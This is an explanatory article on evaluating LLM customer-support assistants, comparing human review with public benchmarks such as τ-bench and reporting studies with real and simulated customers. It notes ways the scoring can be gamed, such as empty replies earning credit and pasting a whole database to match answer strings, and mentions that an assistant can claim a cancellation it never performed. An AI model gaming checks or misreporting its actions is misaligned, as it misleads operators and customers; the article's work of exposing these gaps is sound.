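# Human review in context and public test suites for deployed LLM customer-support assistants

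## What is measured, and what a test score takes for granted

A support assistant is a language model that answers one company's customers, using that company's instructions, documents and tools. Banks, online shops and travel firms run such assistants in chat windows, by email and over the telephone, usually with human staff to handle the cases the assistant cannot settle. To check the quality of the answers, a company can look up how the underlying model scored on a public test suite (more commonly called a benchmark), which is a published, fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to test any model. Or it can have people who know its rules judge the assistant's replies to its own customers. This human review takes many hours of skilled work, so it matters how far a public score can replace it.

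### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a blender arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The shop's software sends the model her message along with standing instructions (what the assistant may promise, what tone to take, when to give up) and usually a routine, an ordered list of steps adapted from the procedure that human staff follow. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at the digital bank Nubank. Nubank versions its instructions, routines, reply templates, tool descriptions and working memory separately, so that staff can change one without rewriting the rest.

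The model then writes a search query, such as "damaged item refund", and the software returns the matching passages of the shop's policy. Next, the model makes a tool call, a structured request to another computer system. It writes the order number in a fixed format, and the order system returns the delivery date, twelve days ago, and the price, €64. Several such rounds may follow. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes the support assistant of the company T-Tech. After each tool result, that assistant's model either makes another call or chooses an outcome, such as an answer, a clarifying question or a handover to a human operator. The surrounding software rejects malformed calls and a third identical call.

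The shop's policy requires a photograph for items over €50. The assistant requests one, calls the refund tool and tells the customer when to expect the money. If the photograph is unclear, the assistant should pass the conversation to a person, along with everything the customer has already explained.

Much can go wrong here without any fault in the model. The search may return last year's policy. The refund tool may pay and then time out, and if the model tries again, a carelessly built tool pays twice. Gupta and colleagues therefore want every action tool to be safe to call repeatedly. Nubank's own figures suggest how much the system around the model matters. Its first assistant for questions about card delivery could only search documents and transfer the customer. Later versions gained a routine, access to courier data and the ability to reissue a card. The self-service rate, the share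 of support requests settled without a human agent, rose by 29 percentage points. The transactional net promoter score, a satisfaction score from a survey sent right after the contact, rose by 37 points. Some of those versions also ran on a newer model, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the surrounding system. But the newer model, GPT-5, skipped the lookup tools before replying, where GPT-4.1 had used them unprompted, until the team added a directive to the instructions.

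The handover to a human worker is also part of the system, and a test of the model alone does not measure its effects. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 11,069 chats that an assistant handled under human supervision on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. Only 35% ended without a person taking over. When monitoring software called in a worker because the request exceeded the assistant's abilities, the chats took 19% longer than comparable chats that people handled throughout, with no detectable difference in customer ratings or repeat contacts. When the software called for help because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale and repeat contacts were 6 percentage points higher. The comparison relies on matching similar chats, and frustrated customers may differ in ways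 the matching missed.

### Four kinds of evidence

Public test suites are cheap and need no customers. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one system on eight suites at roughly $800 in model usage fees. The airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service suite, cost about $22 a run and at most $180. A company learns from a run whether a given model completes the suite's tasks in its test environment, under the suite's scoring rule. Anyone can repeat the run, and a company can compare a dozen models before building anything.

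Human review in context means that people who know the company's rules judge the assistant's replies to its own customers, using the records and policies that applied. These reviewers follow a rubric, a written set of questions and pass conditions for a reply. Call centres have long done something similar with their human staff, but *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that evaluators traditionally audit less than 5% of interactions. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that support staff at Airbnb make these judgements during live work. They choose between two suggested replies, record whether they used one and why, check whether the retrieved documents were relevant, and note what knowledge was missing.

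Human review in context differs from general proofreading because the reviewer has access to the records. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims in replies written by human operators. Using the documents and tool records available to the assistant, they could fully verify only about three quarters of the claims. About half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer records. A reviewer who sees only the conversation has the same difficulty and cannot tell a correct delivery date from an invented one.

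Human review takes time. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, reports that one person needs six to eight minutes to rate a five-minute voice session, so three people need about 35 hours to rate a hundred sessions. Those raters were contractors new to the product, and they scored speech and sound. A reviewer who must also open the order and read the refund policy will probably need longer.

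A model judge is a language model that scores replies against a rubric, and it can score the same hundred sessions for a few dollars. It works from the text or audio, plus any records the company supplies. Its reliability depends on what it is asked to score. In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), an evaluation of an assistant that questions customers and routes their cases, automated scores agreed with human ones 76 to 92% of the time on objective criteria and about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy. Gupta and colleagues also list known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers from the judge's own model. A company therefore needs some human labels before it can trust a model judge's scores.

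Live tests randomly assign real customers to different versions of the assistant and compare outcome measures, which are figures from operations or from the customers themselves, such as handling time, repeat contacts or satisfaction. These tests come closest to measuring what the company wants to know, but they are slow and expose some customers to the mistakes of the worse version. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a general-purpose assistant at Meta, where each result takes seven days and teams compete for a limited number of slots.

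Outcome measures can also disagree. The Alibaba experiment, which assigned workers rather than customers at random, covered 680,676 chats. Among the standardised requests that the assistant was allowed to handle, chats became 16.8% shorter, repeat contacts did not measurably change, and ratings fell by 0.41 points. Customers rated only 17% of all chats. A manager judging by chat length would be more likely to extend the system than one judging by ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that the assistant's writing style lowered ratings, because they fell even in chats that it finished alone and that led to no more repeat contacts than usual. Someone would have to read the chats to check this, because outcome figures cannot confirm it.

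### Agreement and the luck of the draw

Reviewers disagree, and the plain percentage of agreement flatters them when nearly every reply passes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of the same 100 replies and agree on 86. If each passed replies at random at that rate, both would pass a given reply with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. It is low because the reviewers mostly disagree on the important question of which replies are bad. Each failed ten replies, but only three of those were the same.

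A low value still needs interpretation. In the Salesforce study, the model judge came within one point of the average human rating for speech clarity in 91% of sessions, while Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for several raters, was −0.15 among the three humans. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alpha to scores clustered at the top of the scale, which leave little variation to agree about. That explains part of it, but one rater averaged 3.74 on this question and another 4.85, so some of the disagreement was real.

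Sampling adds a separate uncertainty. Expert reviewers at T-Tech examined 722 segments of live conversations and found a critical error in 0.7% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.6%. If the reviewers drew many samples of that size and computed an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate. Larger samples give narrower intervals. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which segments are sampled, not for errors that reviewers overlook or types of request that never enter the sample.

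The same arithmetic applies to public scores. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the fifty τ-bench airline tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of models from that year. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the interval runs from about 40% to 67%, which includes Claude Opus 4's score of 44%. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

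### From a public score to a support desk

Bean and colleagues were mainly concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. One component is predictive validity, or how well the score predicts later performance. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) state that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, so that M and A imply I. Whoever draws the inference has to name the assumptions and find evidence for each. Inferring how a deployed support assistant performs from a public test score requires at least four assumptions.

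A test score applies to a deployed assistant only if the test requests resemble the ones its customers send. A suite may consist of airline bookings in which every traveller has a reservation code, while a shop's customers write "still broken, what now" without an order number, about a purchase they partly paid for with a gift card during a promotion that began last week. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% relied solely on data that was easy to obtain.

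A test score also assumes that the customers in the test behave like real ones. In some suites, a language model plays the customer. It may supply each detail on request and stay to the end, whereas a real person may send half the information, leave partway through and come back annoyed. People also adapt to the assistant they get. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but for difficult requests the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. The better model's first drafts are often excellent, so most of its users come back with something difficult, while users of the weaker model mostly stay with routine requests. Over two rounds, the better model succeeds 81.1% of the time and the weaker one 86.65%. The better model would score higher on a fixed test,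 or at least no lower, but it would lose a live comparison of success rates. The same could happen at a support desk if customers who get a good answer about a delivery go on to raise a disputed charge with the assistant instead of asking for a person.

A test score takes for granted that the system tested is the system deployed. The fourteen models in the leaderboard's airline comparison all ran inside one general-purpose program that gave them the tasks and carried out their tool calls. A shop that picks the top scorer runs it with the shop's own instructions, search and refund tool. If those instructions suited the previous model, the new one may quote delivery dates without opening the order, much as GPT-5 at first failed to look things up at Nubank.

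A test score takes for granted that success means the same thing in the suite as it does with customers. Say the blender's owner writes after the return period has ended and the assistant correctly refuses. The customer doesn't understand the refusal and writes again the next day, but a suite that checks only whether the right records changed counts the first conversation as a pass. At T-Tech, Stoianov and colleagues trained one variant of their assistant to follow the content and presentation of human operators' answers, and a model judge preferred it to the final version in 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner. With real customers, however, the preferred variant closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, while the final version closed 84.4%. A closed conversation may still leave the problem unsolved, since a customer may simply give up, so the team counted repeat contacts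 separately. In a later eight-day live test, the repeat contact rate was 28.9% with their assistant and 34.1% with the company's older bot, which makes giving up a less likely explanation for the gain in that test.

The best worked example of how far a score can fall in use comes from medicine. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial led by Andrew Bean, in which language models named the right condition in 95% of cases from complete, doctor-written descriptions. The figure fell to 83% with patients' own wording, 64% over several turns of conversation, and 34% when real users worked with the models. A better benchmark could capture the first two drops, 31 points together, because they concern the conversations themselves. The remaining 30 points depend on what people do with the answers, which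 no benchmark observes. Those 30 points also include the effect of everything the analysis left out, and Raman and colleagues do not expect the numbers to carry over to other settings. The split may well differ in customer support, because the assistant often issues the refund itself and nobody has to follow its advice.

Wider evidence exists, but none of it comes from customer support. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, with a few from law. In one, about 40% of the programs that the coding assistant Copilot completed contained a known type of security weakness, regardless of their scores on functional tests. In another, a hospital model for detecting sepsis passed its maker's validation but then missed 67% of cases. The collection shows that the gap between test results and performance in use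 occurs in very different fields. It doesn't show how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj gathered cases in which a gap had appeared. Some of the scores, such as the sepsis model's internal validation, also didn't come from a public suite.

A more modest use of public scores is to rank models and ignore the absolute figures. Freiesleben and Zezulka find good support for this in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, models did 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but kept their order. Where users change their behaviour in response to the model, the order has to be checked against live results, and Meta's work shows how much effort this can take. Li and colleagues scored candidate assistants on 4,832 fixed conversations with a classifier that predicted whether a user would return within six hours. They compared the scores with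 113 differences measured in eight later live experiments. The raw score gave the wrong direction for 31 of these differences, but for none after the team had calibrated it, together with other signals, on earlier experiments. A support desk would have to build its own version from scratch, because a customer who returns there within six hours often has a problem that the assistant failed to solve.

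## τ-bench: a public test suite for support agents

τ-bench is the public suite to examine most closely, because its makers wrote it for customer service. The software company Sierra, which sells support assistants to businesses, released the first version in 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, describe two invented businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In each task the assistant talks with a simulated customer over several turns, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. A company could hardly ask for a closer public match to the work of its own support desk.

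### One return, step by step

In one shop task, a language model (GPT-4 in the original suite) follows hidden instructions to play a customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

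The assistant sees none of this. It has the shop's policy and fifteen tools, seven of which change records. It can reach the database only through those tools. To succeed, it has to find the order that Mei Davis's short first message refers to and notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. It then looks up prices and works out that returning the bottle would refund $54.04, while the exchange would save $41.64. It tells her both figures, gets her agreement to the return, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. When the model playing Mei Davis has nothing left to ask, it writes a stop signal and the conversation ends.

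A program scores the assistant by comparing the final database with the one the expected return would produce and searching the assistant's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The assistant passes only if both checks succeed. It can phrase its replies in any way and look up any number of orders, but it fails if it refunds the wrong card.

Yao and colleagues note that an assistant can break the shop's policy and still pass, for example by processing the return without first asking Mei Davis. The comparison also works only if each task has exactly one right ending. To achieve this, the team ran every shop task more than forty times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined the tasks it rarely solved, and rewrote instructions that left a choice open. Mei Davis therefore has a preference for every situation that might come up, which real customers often do not.

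### Eight attempts at the same task

Two customers with the same problem should get the same outcome. An average over single attempts cannot show whether they do, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Nobody can observe that chance directly. The tester therefore runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, counts the successes c, and computes

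pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only successes. If an assistant succeeds in three of four attempts, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.5. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

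An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9 to the eighth power, or 43%. Another assistant that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too. The second assistant is easier for a company to use, because the company can find the type of request that fails and send it to staff, whereas the first assistant may fail any customer. Programmers often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits code, where a test can pick out the version that works, but a support assistant gets only one attempt at a customer's refund request.

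In the 2024 experiments, the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20% and 11%. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. If all those tasks had been equally hard for it, the figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others much less reliably.

Newer models have replaced these two, but one side experiment still helps in interpreting the suite's scores. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33% to 11%, while its shop score fell only from 61% to 57%. Most of the shop's rules are close to common sense, so a model can guess them. A company with unusual rules would learn more from the airline tasks, although those turned out to contain more errors.

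### Later versions and current scores

Sierra has extended the suite twice. τ²-bench (June 2025) gives the customer tools as well and adds telecom tasks in which the assistant has to guide the customer through a repair. τ³-bench (March 2026) adds spoken conversations and banking tasks in which the assistant has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. At launch, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, voice assistants solved 26 to 38% of tasks when the simulated calls included noise, accents and interruptions. Text assistants that reason before replying solved about 85%.

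The older parts no longer separate the best models well. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecom tasks. On the airline tasks, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranked GPT-5.1 first with 80.0% on November 20, 2026. OpenRouter routes users' requests to many hosting companies, and it runs the airline tasks mainly to check whether those companies serve the same model equally well.

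Models have more room to improve on the banking tasks. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of them in March 2026. It solved only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed, so poor searching explained just part of the difficulty. By the beginning of December, the best score had doubled. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%. The differences between these three scores are too small to be a basis for choosing a model.

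*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests whether an AI system can build a support assistant. It gives the system a company's handbooks, spreadsheets and old transcripts, a simulated client with further requirements, and a limit on running costs. It then tests the finished assistant on customers the system has never seen. The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in the coding program Claude Code, built assistants that passed 23.9% of these conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference version that experts wrote. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to requirements the system never gathered and designs it never tried.

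### Credit for doing nothing, and wrong answer keys

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the original suite with an assistant that returns only empty responses. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an assistant based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

This happens because some tasks require the assistant to refuse a request, such as a change to a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. A correct refusal and silence both leave the database unchanged, so the scoring program cannot distinguish them. GPT-4o lost points on some of these tasks by making changes it should have refused, which the silent assistant never did. Zhu and colleagues found a smaller flaw in the text check. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks, an assistant could pass by including the entire database in its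 reply, because the reply would then contain the right string.

The second group of faults concerns the answer keys. A team at Amazon checked every task by hand, and *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists what it found. One shop key included exchanging an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different version. One airline key included $150 in compensation for a delayed passenger, although the policy permits this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither. Some keys counted a booking with no checked bags as correct but the same booking with three free bags as wrong. The team estimated that such errors capped the achievable score at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

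*τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page from Princeton University, reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of these faults only make a task ambiguous without ruling out a pass, which is presumably why the cap is not lower. The two Claude scores in the previous section come from the same 50 tasks.

Wrong keys can lower some assistants' scores more than others and so rank a worse assistant above a better one. Suppose 15 of 50 keys are wrong. A careful assistant solves 32 of the 35 sound tasks and follows the policy on the other 15, for which it gets no credit, so it scores 64%. A careless one solves only 29 of the sound tasks, but on five of the faulty ones it breaks the policy exactly as the key requires, for instance by paying compensation it should have withheld, so it scores 68%.

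The Amazon team corrected the answer keys, accepted several endings where the policy allowed them, and ran three models on both versions. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Shop, original | Shop, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

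GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the repaired ones. The original ranking was weak evidence, since a six-point difference on fifty tasks is three tasks. Even a company that used the suite only to rank models, which seemed the safest use, could have picked the wrong model.

Clearer customer instructions also caused part of the rise. Cuadron and colleagues added missing details to the instructions in 31 airline and 53 shop tasks. Before, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the answer key accepted only one of them. The additions made the grading fairer, but they also made the customers clearer than many real ones, so some of the extra points may reflect easier conversations.

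Sierra's τ³-bench includes many of the corrections, along with fixes from other contributors, including Anthropic. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software, counts more than 75 repaired tasks and notes that the 2024 repository now opens with a warning that nobody updates its tasks. Princeton instead dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks. On the remaining 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a best score of 83.1%, while no assistant reached 59% on all 50. The smaller sample makes the best score less precise. If we treat the 26 tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval around that score can be nearly 30 points wide.

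A silent assistant can still earn credit under the corrected keys. The corrected key for the compensation task contains only two lookups, which leave the database unchanged, so an assistant that does nothing would match the expected result. A simple precaution is to run a silent assistant and report its score beside the others.

### Business procedures and complaints

τ-bench mainly checks how a conversation ends, so it can miss a skipped step, such as the missing confirmation in Mei Davis's return. JourneyBench, which Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond IVR*, represents a company's procedures as graphs, generates support scenarios from them, and uses a User Journey Coverage Score to measure how well the assistant follows the procedure. Across 703 conversations in three fields of business, *Beyond IVR* compares an assistant that worked from one fixed set of instructions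 with one whose software explicitly controlled the policy steps. The second design followed procedures significantly better and let the small model GPT-4o-mini outperform the more capable GPT-4o. A company with strict procedures may therefore gain more from changing the design than from paying for a larger model.

ServiceBench tests how assistants handle complaints, where there may be no single correct record to compare against. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 scenarios in five industries from public complaints that customers had sent to companies on X. The simulated customer has the whole story, reveals it gradually depending on how the assistant responds, and may end the conversation. GPT-5 then gives separate scores from one to five for how the assistant treated the customer, how it ran the process, and whether the remedy suited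 the harm.

The assistants tended to offer money before they understood the complaint, and they did much better when Ng and colleagues gave them the full story at the start. In the retail scenarios, Qwen3-32B got the customer to agree to a solution 94% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86% of the time. A company that tracked only whether customers agreed would have preferred Qwen, even though it offered over 60% more compensation on average and the judge rated its handling lower, at 3.30 points against 3.68.

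These ratings are weaker evidence than a database comparison because they depend on a model's judgment. Ng and colleagues checked them against human ratings and three other judge models. GPT-5, which was also tested, rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly higher overall than itself, which is mildly reassuring.

### The case for public suites

Outsiders could find the faults in τ-bench because the tasks, records and scoring code are public, so anyone can rerun them. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) packages 375 tasks so that a single command starts the test. Programmers at UK Government BEIS rebuilt the suite in their own software and found that Sierra's banking code had no table for one type of report, so reports of that type silently disappeared when an assistant filed them. The scores were unaffected because the expected database had the same gap. The programmers also warn that their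 banking results are not directly comparable with the official ranking, because they left out some of its setup. Outsiders cannot check a company's own support chats this way, because the records are private and the conversations cannot be repeated with the same customers.

That also makes pass^k hard to measure anywhere else. A tester can send Mei Davis to the assistant eight times with the same request and order history. A support desk serves eight different people, so when one gets a worse answer, it is hard to tell whether the assistant was inconsistent or the case was harder.

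Comparing many models is cheap. In 2024 one shop conversation cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer. Princeton's older ranking, *TAU-bench Airline*, lists o4-mini at 56% for $11.36 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% for $180.49. The two-point difference is a single task and means nothing, but Claude Opus 4.1 cost about sixteen times as much. OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* covers 142 models on the airline tasks. Even one conversation per model for each original task would make 7,100 conversations, and reading them at five minutes each would take a person almost 600 hours. Human review is feasible for the two or three candidates that remain after such a comparison.

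A database comparison also tests what the assistant did, regardless of what it wrote. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates scoring programs automatically, gives the database precedence over the conversation because an assistant can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. A model judge's preference for long or polished answers cannot affect the result. A human reviewer gets the same protection only by opening the records, which are complete in a test suite but may be incomplete in live support, as at T-Tech.

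Finally, people can find and fix errors in a public test. Amazon, Anthropic and other companies that build models helped repair this one, even though their own models take it. That would be worrying if the changes were made in private, but competitors can read every change and object. In December 2025 the Princeton team withdrew a whole set of airline results after finding that the assistant's instructions had included examples from the test. A private test set may contain just as many mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a related suite with emotional customers, reports that a manual review of all 580 tasks before release found 101 (17%) that needed correction. A company that writes its own test cases should expect to make similar corrections and set aside time for them.

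Errors in public test suites are slow to be fixed, and some always remain. The corrected tasks in τ³-bench came almost two years after the first τ-bench, and companies kept quoting scores from the faulty version in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues cite the example of SWE-bench, a suite of programming tasks. Developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68%, but 26 of the 500 tasks in the approved set still accepted wrong solutions a year later.

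Publishing a test suite also means that its answers can end up in a model's training data. Shi and colleagues renamed the airline and the shop and replaced every value in their policies so that a model could not recall the published ones. A high score on the original tasks may partly reflect memorization, which will not help an assistant apply a refund policy that its company has never published.

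## τ-bench repeated with people as the customers

Correcting τ-bench's answer keys does not help if simulated customers such as Mei Davis are easier to serve than real ones. Two teams tested whether they are by having people play the customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used all 165 original tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used only 18 shop tasks but recruited participants in four countries.

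### 451 people on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each participant read a task's customer instructions beside a chat window, played that customer, and typed a stop command when finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The team also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the assistant throughout.

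In a survey after the chat, participants rated the assistant's efficiency, the number of clarifying questions and the effort of answering them, how smooth the conversation was, how human the assistant seemed, and its overall performance. They also said whether they would use it again. For task success, they chose from five options, from outright failure to a result beyond their expectations. One option covered requests that the assistant could not fulfil because of the policy, provided it had explained this clearly.

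By τ-bench's own scoring, the assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A company that used the higher figure as a forecast would expect about 22 failures in 100 conversations, but the assistant failed in about 36 in 100 with people.

Four of the simulators were models trained specifically to imitate people, and the assistant did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated role-playing instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A low success rate with a simulator therefore doesn't show that the simulator behaves like a real customer.

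The team also filtered the human conversations, keeping only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey with reasonable care. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If some of the rejected participants were curt or impatient rather than careless, those who remained were easier customers than the full group.

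### Short answers and long apologies

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it unfortunately did not remember the order number. GPT-4o later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three.

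The difference in length is not typical, since Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of turns for people and simulators. The difference in style is. Zhou and colleagues counted how often customer messages had certain features:

| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three words | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
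| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switches to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The last row mostly concerns what happens after the assistant makes a mistake. In an airline task, the assistant brought up the wrong booking, and the participant just repeated "Wrong reservation." GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked the assistant to identify the right booking, and meanwhile told it to add three bags to another one. People also used accusing language more often than any of the simulators.

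Some simulators volunteered far more detail than people did. UserLM-8B gave 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people gave 2.6. An assistant that receives everything at once doesn't have to work out what is missing, so the test can't show whether it would ask for missing details.

To compare all 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined such counts into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each feature they compared the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

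similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For GPT-4o's short messages, this gives 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7, and for its polite ones, about 48. The team averaged the similarities within each of four areas (style, amount of information, clarification and reactions to errors). The index is the mean of six numbers: those four averages, a score for how closely success rates with the simulator match those with people, and a score for how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's.

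Different groups of people scored 92.9 on the index when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o scored 69.3. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3. The index gives a rough ordering at best, because some of its components are crude. For example, it measures formality by the share of messages that contain a long dash.

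### When the customer and the scoring program disagree

When the scoring program marked a conversation as a failure, participants judged it a success 70.6% of the time. They judged 33% of the conversations it had passed to be failures or only partial successes.

If the 63.6% success rate covers the same 495 conversations, the program passed about 315 of them and failed 180. Participants saw a success in about 211 of the passes and 127 of the failures, or 68% overall. That is close to the program's rate, but their judgments matched the program's results in only about 264 conversations, or 53%. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly zero, which means they agreed about as often as they would by chance.

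Part of the 33% is probably not real disagreement, so the figure does not by itself show that the scoring program is wrong and the people are right. When the assistant correctly refuses a request, such as one for a refund, the program passes the conversation, but the customer chooses the survey answer for a policy refusal, which begins with "No". The program passed 81% of the conversations that participants put in this category.

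Participants were in a poor position to judge the failures because they had the customer's instructions but no training in the company's policy. If the assistant announced a refund but sent it to the wrong card, a participant could easily have missed the error, even though the chat window showed traces of the assistant's tool calls.

Faulty answer keys explain another part. The Amazon team's estimate of the highest achievable scores implies that about 15 airline tasks and nine shop tasks had keys that a correct assistant could not satisfy. Those 24 tasks make up about 72 of the 495 conversations. Even if the program wrongly failed all of them and the participants rightly called them successes, more than 50 of the 127 disputed failures would remain.

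The participants themselves may have caused many of those failures. In one shop task that Seshadri and colleagues used, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear all the options and prices, and take the most expensive. A person who accepts the first board offered will consider the exchange a success, but the program will find the wrong item in the database. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of them and the assistant alone for 24.5%. In 45 failures with simulated customers, they blamed the customer for 40.0% and the assistant for 48.9%.

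This also weakens the comparison of 63.6% with 77.8%. Some of the gap arises because real people are harder to serve, and some because paid participants forget part of their script. Customers at a real support desk have no script, so if one settles for the first skateboard, the assistant is right to provide it. To find out who was right in the roughly 230 disputed conversations, a reviewer who knows the policy would have to read each one and check it against the records.

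A simulator cannot replace the participants' opinions either. GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations and rated the assistant's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with only three steps. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. The visible tool traces may have widened the gap in human-likeness ratings, since some participants found the traces made the replies wordy.

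### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both assistant and customer, so a task's success rate could take six values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They chose three tasks at each rate, removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of the 18 tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. Most groups had about 40 people.

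Before involving human customers, the team checked how much the choice of simulator affects the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A buyer who compares two published scores without checking which model played the customer could mistake this nearly nine-point gap for a difference between assistants.

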